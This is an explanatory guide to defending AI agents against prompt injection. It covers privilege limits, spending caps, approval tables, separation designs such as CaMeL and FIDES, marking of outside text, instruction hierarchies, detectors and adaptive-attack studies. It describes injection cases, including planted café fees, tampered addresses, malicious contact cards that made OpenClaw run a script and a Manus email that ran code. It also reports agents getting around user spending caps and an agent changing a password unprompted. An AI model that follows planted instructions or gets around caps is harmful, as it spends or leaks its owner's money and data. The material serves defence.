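Meta also allows an agent's powers to change partway through a session. An agent could browse the web without access to internal systems, then gain that access and lose its ability to communicate, as long as the switch is one-way. Meta's example mentions only communication, but the agent should also lose the power to alter the internal systems, because the web pages it read are still in its context.

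Giving an agent narrow credentials, which security engineers call least privilege, reduces what an attacker can do with the paths that remain. The NCSC's advice of May 2026, as CyberMaterial summarises it, is to give an agent the minimum access for the shortest time, with temporary credentials that the organisation can revoke when the task is done. For the workshop, this means a separate login at each supplier that can place orders but not change the delivery address. OpenAI adds that credentials should stay outside the agent's context. The runtime can log in with a password that the model never sees, so no planted instruction can get the model to repeat it.

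Spending caps still let a misled agent buy things, but they limit the loss. A cap on each order isn't enough, since 40 orders of £150 come to £6,000. If the owner also caps spending at £400 in any seven days and reviews the orders every four weeks, the agent can spend at most £1,600 between reviews. A weekly review lowers that to £400. The cap should be set with the bank, card issuer or supplier, where the agent can't reach it, because nine of the ten models in the Cornell Tech and Yale test got around caps their users had set. OpenAI likewise recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

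A list of permitted recipients stops the agent from paying or messaging strangers. For payments, the list should contain account numbers as well as names, or an email announcing a supplier's "new bank details" could redirect the money. The agent must not be able to edit the list. Messages need more care, because a recipient may be trusted with some information but not all of it. For example, the agent could still send a rival's confidential quote to a timber merchant on the list.

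### The workshop's decision

The owner splits the work into three sessions that share no memory, and installs no skills written by strangers.

The search session reads the open web. She gives it a product and a quantity but no customer names, past prices or logins, so it has almost nothing to leak. It produces a comparison for her to read.

The correspondence session reads the purchasing inbox and the firm's order records. It can draft replies but has no tools to send them or open web pages.

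The reordering session reads the stock spreadsheet and a catalogue of approved products, prices and suppliers that only she can edit. It can place orders within the caps, for delivery to the workshop. Under the Rule of Two, she has to decide whether the spreadsheet counts as trusted input, and she decides that it does because only her employees write to it and the largest possible loss is now small. But an employee's typing error could still turn 10 boxes of screws into 100, which is another reason for the caps.

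Of the original 25 paths, two remain without a person in between. A web page can influence which other pages the search session opens, and the spreadsheet can influence what the reordering session buys. The agent's powers now look like this:

| Action | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web and compare prices | Alone | No logins or private data in the session |
| Draft an email or an order | Alone | The draft stays inside the firm |
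| Reorder a product in the catalogue | Alone | Up to £150 an order and £400 in any seven days |
| Send an email | With approval | The owner sees the recipient and the full text |
| Place a larger order, or order a new product | With approval | She sees the product, supplier, price and total |
| Buy from a new supplier | With approval | She has checked the firm independently |
| Sign or renew a contract | Never | She does this herself |
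| Make a bank transfer | Never | The agent has no bank login |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Never | She phones the supplier on a number she already has |
| Edit the catalogue, the caps or its own permissions | Never | Only her account can do this |

The agent has no credentials for any action marked "never", so the ban doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction. The owner still pays the invoices herself, so she gets less than she wanted. Approval protects her only if she reads what she approves, and Meta acknowledges that its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

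If the caps prove too tight, she can raise them later. Before companies expand an agent's powers, OpenAI advises them to write down credible failures and the actions that need approval. A few months of correct reorders would be evidence that the agent handles routine stock, but wouldn't show how it responds to an attack, because it may not have faced one.

### When not to use an agent

Some organisations have decided that such agents aren't suitable for certain settings. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, because of security concerns that included leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. Local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centres meanwhile announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw, so the country's authorities still saw value in the software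 but restricted it where a failure would do the most harm.

Western agencies have issued advice instead. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems". In a passage quoted by the vendor TinyFish, it also tells organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains until security practices and standards mature.

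Summaries of the guidance differ on whether agents may eventually take on riskier tasks. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) says agents should do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, describes such tasks as the starting point of a gradual deployment. On either reading, an agent with unrestricted access to a firm's bank account and email is a poor first project.

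The NCSC published its own shorter version. According to the news site DIGIT, the NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment unless the organisation can understand, monitor and contain what the agent does. It also wants a named person to be accountable for deploying the agent and for the access it receives. In a firm of eight, the same person probably approves the agent's access, monitors it and switches it off in an emergency. The agent should not run while that person is away unless someone else can take over.

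On 20 August the NCSC added interim advice, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should first assess how much autonomy a system needs and what could go wrong. Formal guidance now in preparation will replace this advice.

The six agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks, since these may carry less risk than an agent. Two of the workshop's three sessions involve varied text, which a language model handles well, but the reordering session only compares a number in a spreadsheet with a minimum and orders a standard quantity from a fixed catalogue. Conventional software can do this in a few lines of code. The owner could use such a program for reordering and keep the model for searching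 and drafting, so that no language model could spend the firm's money without her approval.

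## Keeping outside text from choosing the actions

The workshop's owner still pays every invoice herself, because an agent that has read a stranger's text may pay whomever the text names. She could hand over more of the work if outside text could not determine who gets paid. Since 2023, several research groups have designed agents with this restriction. They assume that a planted instruction will fool any model that reads it, so they don't let that model take actions.

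Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The designs differ mainly in what the part that reads untrusted input can pass to the part that acts.

### A reader without tools

The simplest design uses two models. One reads the web page and summarises it, but has no tools. The other has the tools, but receives the summary instead of the page. If the page contains a planted instruction to send money, the model that reads it can't carry it out.

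The weak point is the summary. In the café case, an accurate summary of the attacker's page would mention the three-dollar fee and how to pay it, so the acting model would face the same false requirement as the single agent did, even if the reading model wasn't fooled. If the attacker does fool the reading model, he can also influence the wording of the summary. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, warned that the output of a model that reads untrusted data can carry the same attack, or a modified version of it, into the next model.

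A summary could even help the attacker, because it removes the HTML that, in Khodayari and colleagues' test, seemed to help models recognize hidden text.

The reader can safely return something much narrower, such as a number, a date or one item from a fixed list. Ordinary code can check that the answer has the right form and reject anything else. A price of £14.20 may be false, but it can't contain an instruction to the acting model. However, most of what makes a language model useful as a reader can't be expressed in these forms.

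### Two models and a controller

Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern to let longer text through without showing it to the acting model. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text. A conventional program called the controller sits between them, storing text under names such as VAR1 and giving the privileged model only the names.

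For the earlier request about the iPad, the run would go as follows:

1. The privileged model requests a search of the mailbox for "iPad". The controller runs it, stores the four emails as VAR1, and reports only that VAR1 exists.
2. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to find the purchased iPad in VAR1. The controller passes on the emails and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model requests a message to the brother containing VAR2. The controller inserts the stored text and sends the message.

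The stranger's email reaches only the quarantined model. The email could cause a wrong or rude answer in VAR2, and the brother would receive that answer. But it can't add a fourth step or change the recipient, because the model that set the steps and the recipient never received the email.

This protection weakens when the recipient also has to come from outside text. Willison (2025) illustrates the flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with an example from the Google DeepMind researchers who found it. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. When the quarantined model extracts the address, an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which doesn't see the extracted address, then sends the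 document there. The attacker can therefore steal the document by changing one value, without changing the plan.

In 2023 Willison had already called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and it fails if one mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The text shown to users can also persuade them to do something harmful themselves, such as copying private data into a website.

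### CaMeL

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind addressed the flaw with a system called CaMeL. It keeps the two models but also records where each value came from.

First, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nothing has been fetched yet, so the program is based only on the request. The program specifies which tools to call, in what order, and where each result goes.

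A purpose-built interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. When a line needs something from untrusted text, such as an email address, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a specified format. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it. If it computes one value from another, the tags carry over to the new value.

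Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, the policy might let the agent read email at any time but send it only to a trusted recipient. In Bob's case, the address came from the meeting notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. It can still allow the message if the user has already approved the address. Otherwise, it prompts her for approval.

### How trust spreads from one value to the next

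The general method is called information-flow control, and it is much older than language models. Each piece of data gets a label, and software works out the label of anything derived from it. For trust, the rule is that a result is no more trusted than its least trusted input. If T stands for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for the operation that combines two labels, then

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

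An email that the agent writes from the owner's instructions and a web page is therefore untrusted, even if only a few words came from the page.

A second label can track secrecy by listing who may read the data. Anything derived from two documents may go only to people who are allowed to read both:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the workshop has quotes from two rival timber merchants. Only the workshop and the merchant who sent a quote may read it, so only the workshop may read a comparison of the two. If the agent tries to email the comparison to either merchant, the software blocks the email, even though both merchants are on the list of permitted recipients.

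Applying the rule to a language model is awkward because nobody can reliably trace which part of its context produced an answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the answer the combined label of everything in the context. One untrusted email in the context makes every later action the model proposes untrusted.

Microsoft's FIDES avoids this in most cases by hiding data in named variables, as in the Dual LLM pattern. It hides only data that would lower the context's trust, so the model still sees the fields that outsiders can't write. The model chooses one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the whole plan at the start. The model can open a variable if it needs to, but from then on its context counts as untrusted and the policy blocks most consequential actions.

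### Paying an invoice

Suppose the workshop's owner tells such an agent: "Pay the invoice on Harwood Timber's page." The planner sees only that sentence and a list of available tools, and writes this:

```
supplier = address_book("Harwood Timber")     # trusted
page     = fetch(supplier.invoice_page)       # untrusted
total    = read_with_model(page, "total due",
                           format = money)    # untrusted
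pay(to = supplier.account, amount = total)
```

The policy for the last line treats its two values differently:

```
pay(to, amount):
    the decision to pay must be trusted
    "to" must be trusted
    "amount" may be untrusted, up to £2,000
    otherwise, ask the owner
```

The decision to pay is trusted because it was in the plan before the agent read the page. The account number is trusted because it came from the address book. The total is untrusted because the model that read it may have been misled, but the policy accepts an untrusted total below the limit. FIDES can also treat parts of one call differently, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message while letting the text come from a web search.

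If an attacker changes the page to announce new bank details, the change has no effect because the program doesn't take bank details from the page. If the planner had mistakenly written the program to take the account number from there, the number would be labeled untrusted and the interpreter would stop the payment. A planted instruction to forward the owner's email also fails, because the model that reads the page has no tools and its answer must be an amount of money.

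However, the attacker can change the total from £190 to £1,900, and the agent will pay it. The money goes to Harwood Timber, so an outsider gains little, but the owner has overpaid by £1,710 and must ask for it back. Harwood could also post a false total. If the owner's firm has a purchase order, the plan should take the amount from there and use the page only as a check.

The address book should be labeled trusted only if outside text can't get into it. If another session updates suppliers' details from incoming emails and saves them without the label marking them as untrusted, an attacker's account number will later be treated as trusted. The owner still needs her rule that only she may change bank details.

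### Six patterns

CaMeL is a general design, but a developer with a narrower task can often use something simpler. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from ETH Zurich, Google, IBM and several other organisations, describe six design patterns and apply them to ten examples, including a booking assistant, a CV screener and a programming agent.

| Pattern | How it works | What outside text can still do |
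|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing to the choice of action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a limited answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
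| Dual LLM | The acting model handles outside text only by name | Change a value, such as an address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change a value, unless a policy stops it |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply through the retrieved results |

Context minimisation defends against a different attacker, the user. In the catalogue's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The software turns the request into a database query and then deletes the request, so the added text never reaches the model that writes the quote.

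Map-reduce suits the first half of the workshop's invoice work. If the owner wants this month's invoices sent to her accountant, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to the accountant, but could do the same with a real invoice. The malicious file can't affect how the agent handles the other files.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't expect general-purpose agents to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They recommend building agents that can't do arbitrary tasks. This is a large concession for someone who installed OpenClaw because it can do anything, but a firm that wants invoices paid may lose nothing.

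### What separation costs

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks planted in the data. According to Willison, the CaMeL paper claims to have "effectively" solved the benchmark. It also says that prompt injection itself is not solved.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and judged that they didn't count. Across all the designs, the attacks they discounted included some that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover such attacks, though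 an agent's owner might still mind them.

The price was in completed tasks. The table gives the share completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged equally across the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, and FIDES completed 50%. Hiding data in variables therefore recovered only a small part of that loss. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o, which mixed up variable names and made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate in the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old now, and current ones would presumably lose less.

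Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss for designs of this type at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They object to the comparison behind such figures because it credits an ordinary agent with every task it finishes, as if nobody had to supervise it. They argue that a careful user has to approve every consequential action an ordinary agent takes, while a separated agent needs approval only when the policy can't clear an action. They propose comparing how much each agent completes on its own.

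The Prudentia system extends FIDES by telling the model what the policies are, so that the model can plan around them. The model must also justify opening a variable before it does so. The results below are from AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Design | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
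| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals against 36.8 for FIDES, but it also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

The argument is reasonable for a user who would otherwise approve everything. It is weaker for someone who lets OpenClaw run overnight without approvals, because she must choose between an unsafe agent that finishes the work and a safe one that leaves some of it undone. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that a person asked about an attack will always refuse it.

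Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark that plants attacks in posts on copies of the websites GitLab and Reddit. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But WASP included only two kinds of user task, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent could do both without reading what anyone had written.

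These zeros come from conventional code that blocks the action whatever the model proposes, so a longer test wouldn't be expected to find a rate of 1% or 2%. The zero in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios showed only how a model happened to respond. The code's result depends on whether the labels and policies are right.

### Agents that work from the screen

Separation is hardest for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because it normally looks again before every action and what it sees includes outside text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes its entire program without seeing the screen. The program therefore has to cover whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice, a login page or a browser that is already open. At each of these points, a second model checks the screen to see whether a stated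 condition holds, and the interpreter runs the matching branch.

The average program contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and report that it keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For that figure, they counted a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. An owner can't rely on repeated attempts when a failed one may already have changed something. On a single attempt, the agent completed 28% of the same tasks.

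Token use depended heavily on the design. The CaMeL version processed 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES processed 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

Outside content can still mislead the model that looks at the screen. If the model mistakes an advertisement for a cookie notice, the agent clicks on the advertisement, even though every step it takes is in the approved program. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screen with the page's code and using a second model as a check, but attacks got past both. A policy on values helps little, because the effect of a click depends on what is clicked, while "pay" has a fixed meaning. An agent with dedicated payment and email tools is easier to protect than one that does the same work through a browser window.

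### When the page has to decide what happens next

An agent can't plan its actions in advance for some requests. If the user asks it to deal with whatever the accounts department wants in today's email, the email has to determine the actions. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent and count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as this type, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these, which is correct from a security point of view.

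FIDES can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether any email requests a meeting, and let the planner see the answer. The planner can also offer a short list of possible jobs and have the quarantined model choose one. These answers are meant to be too small to hold an instruction. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that this is a deliberate exception to the guarantee, and that the FIDES evaluation didn't use it. Even a one-word answer can have a large effect, since a "yes" to "Is this invoice genuine?" may release a £15,000 payment.

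Prudentia has the user endorse a text before the planner reads it. If an email contains ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving each action. This saves effort, but it makes the whole email trusted, including any lines the user only skimmed.

Foerster and colleagues argue that tasks often depend on outside data less than they appear to, because a good planner can anticipate most of what it will encounter. Their results support this for routine steps such as closing a cookie notice. Planning ahead doesn't help when a developer wants a program installed according to the instructions on its web page, because the developer doesn't know the steps.

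Simple labels also miss the influence that outside text can have through a condition in the plan. Suppose the plan says to pay Harwood a £50 late fee if its page marks the invoice as overdue. The account and the amount are both trusted, but the page's content determines whether the payment happens. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes from a formal analysis that labels that track data but not such decisions don't protect every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close this gap by also labelling whatever depends on the condition. Costa and colleagues chose not to go that far for secrets, arguing that full protection would come close to forbidding the agent any publicly visible action once it had read something confidential.

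### Labels that spread and policies that someone must write

The agent's context can only become less trusted as it works. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the model still fetched the list of all channels. Outsiders could have influenced that list, so the context became untrusted and the agent could no longer finish the task. Prudentia's planning step is meant to prevent such needless reading. Costa and colleagues describe another approach, which they didn't use, that identifies the messages that influenced the model's answer, regenerates the answer from those alone, and gives it their label. This blocks less, but the guarantee then depends on how reliably the messages are identified.

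Someone also has to decide what counts as trusted. For the FIDES tests, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That gives a clear baseline, but an owner has no list of future attacks. She has to work out who could have written each field, as she did for the agent's sources in the workshop, and a single wrong label can undo the protection. The labels do have one advantage over a model's judgement, which is that ordinary code assigns them when it reads the data. In a data injection attack, the forged email therefore stays part of the untrusted body, however convincing it looks.

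The other burden is writing and maintaining policies, which the CaMeL paper lists as a main limitation, along with the risk that users tire of questions and approve everything. Willison, who has worked on web security for two decades, writes that he is nervous about any system that makes users think about security policies. He hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. FIDES needed only three generic policies for all of AgentDojo, which suggests that a vendor could supply most of them. But generic policies wouldn't include specific details, such as the fact that Harwood's invoices are never more than £2,000.

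All these designs also trust the user's request, the tool descriptions and the planner itself. A malicious OpenClaw skill would be on the trusted side, so its instructions could enter the plan. A plan that follows every rule can also be a bad one. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the model the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions, which outsiders can write. The model treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. No policy forbade this, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

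### Whether agents in use work this way

Many research designs now take this approach. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists three more (DRIFT, ACE and PFI) that keep the planner away from outside text. The code for CaMeL and FIDES is available for developers to adapt.

The popular agents work differently, according to published descriptions. Kolluri and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot rely on a person's confirmation before consequential actions. Copilot's chat in the Visual Studio Code editor can read things on its own but asks before doing anything else. OpenClaw is even further from separation. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes agents like OpenClaw as combining untrusted input, autonomous action and privileged access in a single loop. *Security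 Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) likewise describes OpenClaw's rules, files, skills and tool results as one assembled context.

Both accounts of OpenClaw date from the spring, before version 2.0, and neither rules out a separated mode in its settings or in a rival product. It is unclear whether any widely used agent now includes one. Owners should assume that theirs doesn't unless the documentation explains which part reads outside text and what that part cannot do.

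The workshop doesn't have to wait for a vendor, because its invoices follow the same four steps every month. A programmer can write those steps once and use a language model only to find the total on the page. Only the program would have the bank login. The owner gives up very little, because a repeated task like paying Harwood doesn't need an agent to plan new steps.

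## Filtering what the agent reads and training models to resist

The workshop can pay its invoices with a fixed program because the steps never change. Most agents in use don't separate their steps from the text they read, so their developers try to make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions in that text. They can mark outside text in the context, train the model to rank its sources of instructions, screen the text with a separate detector, or train the model on attacks that have already worked.

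### Marking text that came from outside

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks where each part of the model's context came from. The software might put special markers around a fetched web page, with a note in the base instructions that the text between them is information, not orders. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes spotlighting as a prompt-level defence, which changes only how the software presents the outside text, not the text itself. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both methods use few resources, and a developer can add them without retraining the model.

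Marking works only if the software marks everything that outsiders can write, and OpenClaw didn't. Yohann Sillam of the security company Imperva found that it wrapped fetched web pages in a marker for untrusted content but pasted shared contacts, electronic business cards and locations straight into the user's message. A contact's name can be any text, and a phone shows only the start of a long name. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes tests in which the user passed a prepared contact to an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the agent downloaded and ran the researchers' script. A business card and a location label had the same effect.

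An instruction hidden in a picture failed, although OpenClaw didn't put pictures inside the marker either. Imperva suspects that developers had trained the model to resist this attack because it was already well known. If so, training can protect an agent when content isn't marked, but perhaps only against well-known attacks. The tests were demonstrations, so they don't show how often such attacks would work.

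OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.4.23, which moves the names and labels into a separate channel for untrusted data. The Hacker News (2026) reported both this flaw and a phishing weakness that another company, Varonis, found in the agent. No patch fixes the phishing weakness, and the remedy is to limit what the agent can do on its own. Imperva saw similar gaps in other assistants, and no standard governs how software should turn a shared contact into text for a model. The group messages in the LivePI test had the same problem, because OpenClaw labeled them the same way as the owner's requests. An owner should therefore check each input channel separately.

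### Ranking the sources of instructions

A marker helps more if the model has learned what to do with it. The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a policy for conflicts between instructions, and developers train models to follow it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order that OpenAI now uses:

system > developer > user > tool

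The system message comes from the model's provider, and the developer message comes from whoever built the application. Web pages and emails reach the model as tool results, which rank lowest.

The policy has an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the instructions from source i allow, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

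The model follows instructions from each source unless they conflict with those from a higher-ranked source. For example, if the owner says to send the answer only to her brother and an email says to copy in another address, the model ignores the email's instruction.

This settles conflicts, but a planted instruction needn't conflict with anything. The café owner asked her agent to do whatever was needed to get trade prices, and according to the hidden paragraph, a small fee was needed. Read literally, the formula allows the agent to follow the page's instruction. If she had added "don't pay anyone", the page's instruction would have conflicted with hers, and hers would have taken priority. Findings by Ma and colleagues fit this. They sorted user requests into those that specify everything, those that name an action but leave its details to outside content, and those that leave the action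 itself to the content. Attacks succeeded much more often against the last group.

Training a model to follow the hierarchy is hard, partly because a model can score well by refusing too much. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5-Mini deliberately simple tasks, such as never revealing a PIN. For each task, an attacking model wrote a lower-ranked message that conflicted with the rule, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it within a fixed budget. A short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini's replies followed the rule. Some tasks were harmless requests worded to look forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure.

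Human testers then attacked the trained model, adapting as they went. It followed the higher-ranked instruction in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8% before training. It did as well as before on science questions and slightly better on mathematics, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. That seems a good trade-off for an agent, although nearly 12% of the human attacks still worked.

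Other models may do worse. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites evidence that a claim of expertise can override the ranking of instructions.

### Detectors and their false alarms

A detector is a separate model that screens content before the agent's main model reads it, or screens the main model's output. Many are small language models trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. Developers can add a detector to any agent, and vendors often advertise high scores.

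A detector that scores well can still raise too many false alarms to be practical, because malicious pages are rare. Suppose 1 page in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a million pages, it would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of its roughly 10,100 alarms would be real.

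In general, if m is the share of pages that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean pages that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

md / (md + (1 − m)f)

The same detector gives very different results depending on where it is used. The first row of this table describes an inbox under heavy attack, and the last row uses the rate of planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in a public web archive.

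| Share of items that are malicious | Real alarms per million items | False alarms per million items | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 8 in a million | about 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

Checking each alarm in the middle row for one minute would take a person 168 hours, or about four working weeks. She would find at most 95 malicious pages, and the other five would still have reached the agent. After the first hundred false alarms she would probably stop reading carefully and might miss some of the 95.

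For half of the alarms in that row to be real, the detector would have to flag only about 1 clean page in 10,500. Its maker can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the detector flags a page, but the detector then misses more attacks. The 95% detection rate also comes from the attacks in the maker's test, so it may not hold for attacks written to get past the detector.

### A warning after the fact

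Detecting a malicious instruction does little good if the agent has already acted on it. In 2026, the security company Salt Labs tested the connection between Gmail and Manus, a general-purpose AI agent. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus at first flagged a hidden instruction in an email as malicious. But the researchers noticed that the agent had been trying to follow the instruction until a security mechanism interrupted it. The safeguard therefore depended on recognising each dangerous action in time.

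In a later attempt, code from an email ran on the server where Manus was working, and the warning reached the owner only afterwards. The code was a harmless test statement, and Salt Labs says the flaw has since been fixed. But if an agent makes a bank transfer, a warning that arrives afterwards is too late to prevent it. Owners evaluating a detector should check whether the software waits for the detector's result before it carries out a tool call.

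### Training on attacks that worked

The fourth method trains the agent on successful attacks. OpenAI does this for its Atlas browser agent, in the programme that produced the resignation email. An attacking model searches for planted instructions that fool the agent, and OpenAI trains a new version to resist them, giving priority to the attacks that fool the current version. The attacking model then starts work on the new version. Engineers also use records of the successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

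OpenAI chose reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacking model for successful attacks, because the method can learn from a result that comes late. A harmful task such as a bank transaction takes many steps, and it only becomes clear at the end whether the attack worked. Reinforcement learning also lets OpenAI spend more computing power on the search as its models improve. The attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. OpenAI can also feed new techniques it sees in real attacks into the loop.

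The training teaches the agent to resist attacks that this attacking model can find, but it gives no assurance that the agent will resist attacks that neither the model nor anyone at OpenAI has found.

### Twelve defences against determined attackers

Researchers have often tested defences only against a fixed list of known attacks. Such tests give little indication of how well a defence works against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises each attempt until one works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Ten were aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules.

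The researchers kept as far as possible to the test that each defence's developers had used, and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat that defence. They checked by hand that none of the successful attacks merely exploited a fault in the scoring. They also held a competition in which over 500 people tried to defeat some of the defences.

All twelve defenses failed completely or substantially. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for the majority. The table lists the defenses most relevant to an agent that reads the web.

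| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by origin | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with those in a second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

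Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%. Combining detectors didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector that caught them would also have flagged a lot of ordinary text. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers between them succeeded every time. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had earlier bypassed eight defences, with success rates consistently over 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

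These percentages aren't estimates of how often attacks would succeed against a particular owner's agent. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and, for the detectors, feedback on how suspicious each attempt had looked. They tested whether a defence could be broken and deliberately didn't measure how much work that took. The tests also differed between defences, so the 71% attack success rate against PIGuard doesn't prove that it is the best detector in the table.

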